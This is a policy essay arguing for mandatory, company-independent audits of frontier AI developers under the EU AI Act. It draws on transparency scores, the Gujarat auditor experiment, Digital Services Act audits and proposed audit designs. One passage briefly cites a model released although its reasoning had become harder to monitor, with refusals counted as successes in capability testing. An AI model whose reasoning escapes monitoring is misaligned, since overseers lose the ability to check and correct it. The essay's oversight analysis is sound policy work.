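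On the first premise, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 concern how the company built its model, including the data, computing power and training methods. The median company scored 6 out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney scored 0.

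| Subject | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as its size and languages | 15% |
| Computing power | 26% |
| How the company obtained its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release of the model | 69% |

Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much computing power their final training run used. About half of the companies described their training stages and the purpose of each, fewer than in earlier editions.

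The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some of the others were stricter. The index covers only what companies tell the public, and the models date from before the Act's duties began. The AI Office can now request much of the missing information. IBM met all 34 of the indicators on how it built its model, so this kind of disclosure is possible. But IBM had less to lose from it than the leading developers, because its Granite 3 model cost only $10 million in total, by its own account.

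The index also supports the second premise. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue the company. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a high score could partly reflect memorised answers.

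As for the third premise, five companies named the outside parties they had contracted to assess risks, but Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. Companies have become more open since then, but they still decide which assessors to invite, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The fourth premise matters because a company that does not pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, turn this into a mathematical model with an AI company, a business that buys its product, and a regulator that can impose a penalty only if it has evidence. In slightly simplified notation, the company's effort to prevent harm is

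*e* = (*F* / *k*) × (*H* + *A*),

up to the point where no harm remains. *F* is the size of the penalty and *k* reflects how quickly the cost of effort rises. *H* is the pressure from evidence that the company's own disclosures and its customer's monitoring produce, and *A* is the pressure from independent audits. The company is as open as its customers or the law require and no more, because further openness costs money and produces evidence against it. A customer that can't easily change supplier also has little reason to look for faults.

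In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the company does nothing. Without independent audits, it is 37% when the customer is locked in and 27% when switching is easier. Adding audits with an *A* of 1 brings it to zero. By the same equations, an *A* of about 0.42 would be enough to bring it to zero, even for a locked-in customer.

These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody should expect audits to eliminate harm. *A* stands for evidence the company cannot suppress. Even a compulsory audit would provide little such evidence if the company chose the auditor, briefed it and redacted its report.

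### What other laws require

Very few governments have acted on this argument. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that, like the EU, have no developer at the very front of the field. It lists 136 provisions on evaluating AI, but only six are in binding law. Most of the others are in guidance, strategies or bills that have not passed.

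Two of the six, Article 55 of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework law, impose a duty on the developer of a model, though the paper's abstract counts only the EU. Neither requires an independent audit of how a company trained its model. A third, a 2025 resolution of Brazil's judicial council, requires audits, but of the impact assessments for AI that courts use.

Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow or require an independent third party, with some doing both. Lawmakers who called for independence mostly borrowed the idea from financial supervision or data protection. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria, for example, would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. These figures count a minor guideline the same as a major statute, so they describe the written rules better than what companies experience.

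The study does not cover China or the United States. California came close to requiring audits with Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

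Political support has grown since. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a testing requirement need not include an independent audit, since a company can test its own model.

### How Gujarat made its auditors more honest

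The best evidence on the fifth premise comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there with a high potential to pollute must have a yearly environmental audit, and they choose and pay the auditor themselves.

Gujarat already had rules against abuse. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, usually less than the cost of taking all the required measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

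The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers and the state regulator changed the system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
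- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. The new system reduced the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new one, where their income didn't depend on pleasing the factory.

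The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to fear from an honest report. An AI audit would similarly need a regulator willing to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

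Repeating an auditor's measurements suits AI well. A second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on the same saved version of the model, or recalculate the auditor's estimate of the training compute from the same logs. This would not work for judgements, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate, because two honest auditors could disagree. Assigning auditors at random is also harder when there are few of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, many more than could examine the training of an advanced AI model today.

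### The record of the Digital Services Act

The largest platforms mostly hire large accounting and consulting firms for their annual audits under the Digital Services Act. In the first round, published in late 2024, EY audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X.

The law has several rules to keep auditors independent. Their fees may not depend on the result, they may not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and, as Cen and Alur note, they may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a three-year limit, which did not prevent false reports. But the European reports are public, so an auditor that covers up an obvious failure risks its reputation.

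The auditor judges the platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors recorded failures in the first round of audits. A platform that does not get a fully positive opinion has a month to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations.

Critics objected mainly to the audit criteria. For example, the law requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner but defines neither word, so some auditors tested platforms against the platforms' own definitions. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were the subjects of greatest concern.

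The audits haven't replaced investigations either. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, before the first audit reports existed, and fined the company €120 million two years later.

Compulsory audits can fail more simply if companies have too much freedom to decide whether the law covers them. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. When researchers checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began, they found only 18 audit reports. Employers had considerable freedom to decide that the law didn't cover their tools. The AI Act's compute threshold would leave AI companies less room to do this, though they could still dispute the figure.

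### Are there standards to audit against?

An auditor needs criteria, and many of those for AI do not exist yet. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast AI with finance and healthcare, where auditors have established tools and metrics. They add that developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. Schwab and colleagues also found that most legal provisions that call for safety testing do not specify which test to use or what result would count as a failure.

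This is a good reason not to require a general verdict on whether a model is "safe", but a weaker reason to reject audits altogether. An auditor can check many claims about training without a theory of safety. For example, if the company has kept its logs, code and files, an auditor can use them to establish whether the company counted the computing power used for discarded synthetic data, whether the scoring code matches its documentation, and whether the company ran the nerve-agent filter on the data it actually used.

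Mandatory audits could also improve record-keeping, and this might be their greatest benefit. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes auditing as an active process of making things auditable. The AI Act does not currently require companies to save their checkpoints, but a company that knows an auditor will ask for them next year has a reason to save them now.

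A harder problem is that companies write many of the criteria themselves. Under the Code of Practice, they decide what level of risk they will accept. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure even if that procedure was too lenient. The platform audits had the same weakness.

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes a partial solution. The Office would publish a list of the steps in a model's life at which developers have to make judgement calls, and companies would have to state what they decided at each step and on what principle. Her examples include OpenAI's decisions to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes when it tested the model's abilities, and to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. She argues that more experts would not settle such questions, because they would still be grading the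 company against its own standards.

She does not want regulators to set fixed standards, because the technology changes too quickly. The list would instead let the Office compare companies and challenge those whose choices were unusual. If four developers each tested a version of their model that does not refuse requests, and a fifth tested only its public version, the fifth would have to explain why.

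The proposal would work better with an audit. Without one, a company could leave out an embarrassing decision or invent a principle to justify it afterwards, and the Office would have to rely on the company's account. An auditor could compare the entry with the minutes and test results from the time. But if every developer made the same bad choice, this comparison would not reveal it, so the Office would still need to set a few minimum standards.

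### Too few auditors

The shortage of specialists is a bigger problem for compulsory audits than the cost. Suppose an audit takes ten specialists six months, and each specialist costs €250,000 a year. One audit would then cost €1.25 million, a small sum for a company that spends many times as much on a training run. But auditing fifteen providers once a year would take 75 full-time specialists, about twice as many people as the Office has in its whole AI safety unit.

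Some potential auditors have ties to both AI companies and the Office. METR, which works with Anthropic and OpenAI, also has a contract to help the Office with methods for assessing loss of control, according to Schwab and colleagues. Requiring every company to hire an auditor immediately would probably create more work for consulting firms with little experience of training AI models.

Lawmakers could start with a narrower audit, limited to computing power, data handling and record-keeping. Engineers who have never tested a model for dangerous abilities could do this work. Regulators can also check a sample of companies' own measurements. Cen and Alur point out that American carmakers test the fuel economy of their own cars and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the results. Predictable demand for audits would also give people a reason to train as auditors, though this would take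 years.

### Delay, security and false assurance

An audit that a company must pass before each release could delay useful products, including security fixes. A yearly audit of the company's procedures and its models from the past year avoids this because no release has to wait for it. But developers replace their models every few months, so customers may have moved on to a newer one by the time the auditor reports. The findings would still be useful if the company trained the new model in the same way. A pre-release test for dangerous abilities would remain necessary.

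An audit would carry the same security risks as other outside access, but a yearly schedule would at least give companies time to arrange safe access.

The most serious objection may be that a poor audit is worse than none. A customer who sees that a company passed may stop asking questions, and a regulator may look elsewhere. Gujarat's old system produced a steady supply of reassuring reports, many of them false. (The regulator had at least stopped believing them, and reviewed them mostly as a formality.)

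In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show the quality of an audit. Brundage leads AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes independent auditing and took part in the enclave test of Gemini. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, much as the better outside evaluators do now. Levels 2 and 3 give auditors more access and cover more of the company. At level 4, auditors verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. Governments could rely on level 4 to check compliance with a treaty.

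Such a scale would let readers distinguish an audit based on a week of queries from one based on a year of access to the training logs, even if neither found anything wrong. Lawmakers could also require a low level now and raise it as methods improve. Level 4 is a long way off because it depends on techniques for verifying training that are not yet practical for the largest models. Companies might advertise their level, and customers might mistake a high level of assurance for a high level of safety.

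### Four ways to organise an audit

Most of these problems depend on who selects the examiner, who pays, what the examiner can see and who gets to read the result.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | What the examiner sees | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditor, as under the Digital Services Act | The company | The company | What the auditor needs to check legal duties | The regulator, and the public with secrets removed |
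| Assigned auditor, as in Gujarat | The regulator or a lottery | A central pool | What the law specifies | In Gujarat, the regulator and the factory |
| Evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The model, and perhaps some training records | The Commission, which need not publish it |
| Resident inspectors, as Hungary proposes | A public authority | Presumably the public or a fee on companies | Potentially, training as it happens | Not settled |

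Letting companies hire their own auditors is the easiest design to introduce, because lawmakers could copy the system for platforms, but it also has the strongest evidence against it. Cen and Alur use the term "third-party auditor" only for auditors that the examined organisation has not hired, so the platforms' auditors would not qualify.

Assigned auditors don't have to please a client. A fee on companies could pay for them. The EU already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. Under that cap, a company with a net income of €20 billion would pay at most €10 million, enough for eight of the audits in the earlier example. But a company that made a loss would pay nothing, and some AI developers spend more than they earn, so turnover or training compute would be a better basis for the fee.

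In an Article 92 evaluation, the right party already chooses and pays the evaluator, but the evaluation happens only when the Commission decides to hold one, usually because something has caused concern. A company that attracts no attention could go years without being evaluated, and may have deleted its training records by the time it is.

Resident inspectors would have the best chance of seeing those records. They could watch a reward change from one week to the next and talk to the engineers who changed it. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside the companies. The EU would need new legal powers to do this and, where a company trains its models in California, probably American consent. Hungary seems aware that the problem extends beyond the EU, since its minister Zoltán Tanács has called for an international agreement on developing AI safely (Bede, 2026,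 *Tanács Zoltán*).

Inspectors who spend years in one company can also start to see things its way. The American nuclear regulator, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, moves them to other sites for this reason. With only a few dozen specialists, the AI Office would find it difficult to do the same.

On the present evidence, the EU has a good case for requiring yearly audits of providers of models with systemic risk, but only if the companies do not choose the auditors. The audits should begin with facts about training that a second team can check, and the auditors should state publicly what they could not examine. Copying the platform audits would be quicker, but would probably produce long reports on whether companies had followed their own rules.

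The Commission could try a modest version without new legislation. Its power to investigate systemic risks does not require suspicion, so it could evaluate a few providers each year and choose some of them at random. If it picked three out of 15 at random every year, each provider would have a 20% chance of being evaluated in a given year and a 67% chance of being evaluated at least once in five years. A company chosen this way might well argue in court that random selection does not justify examining its model.
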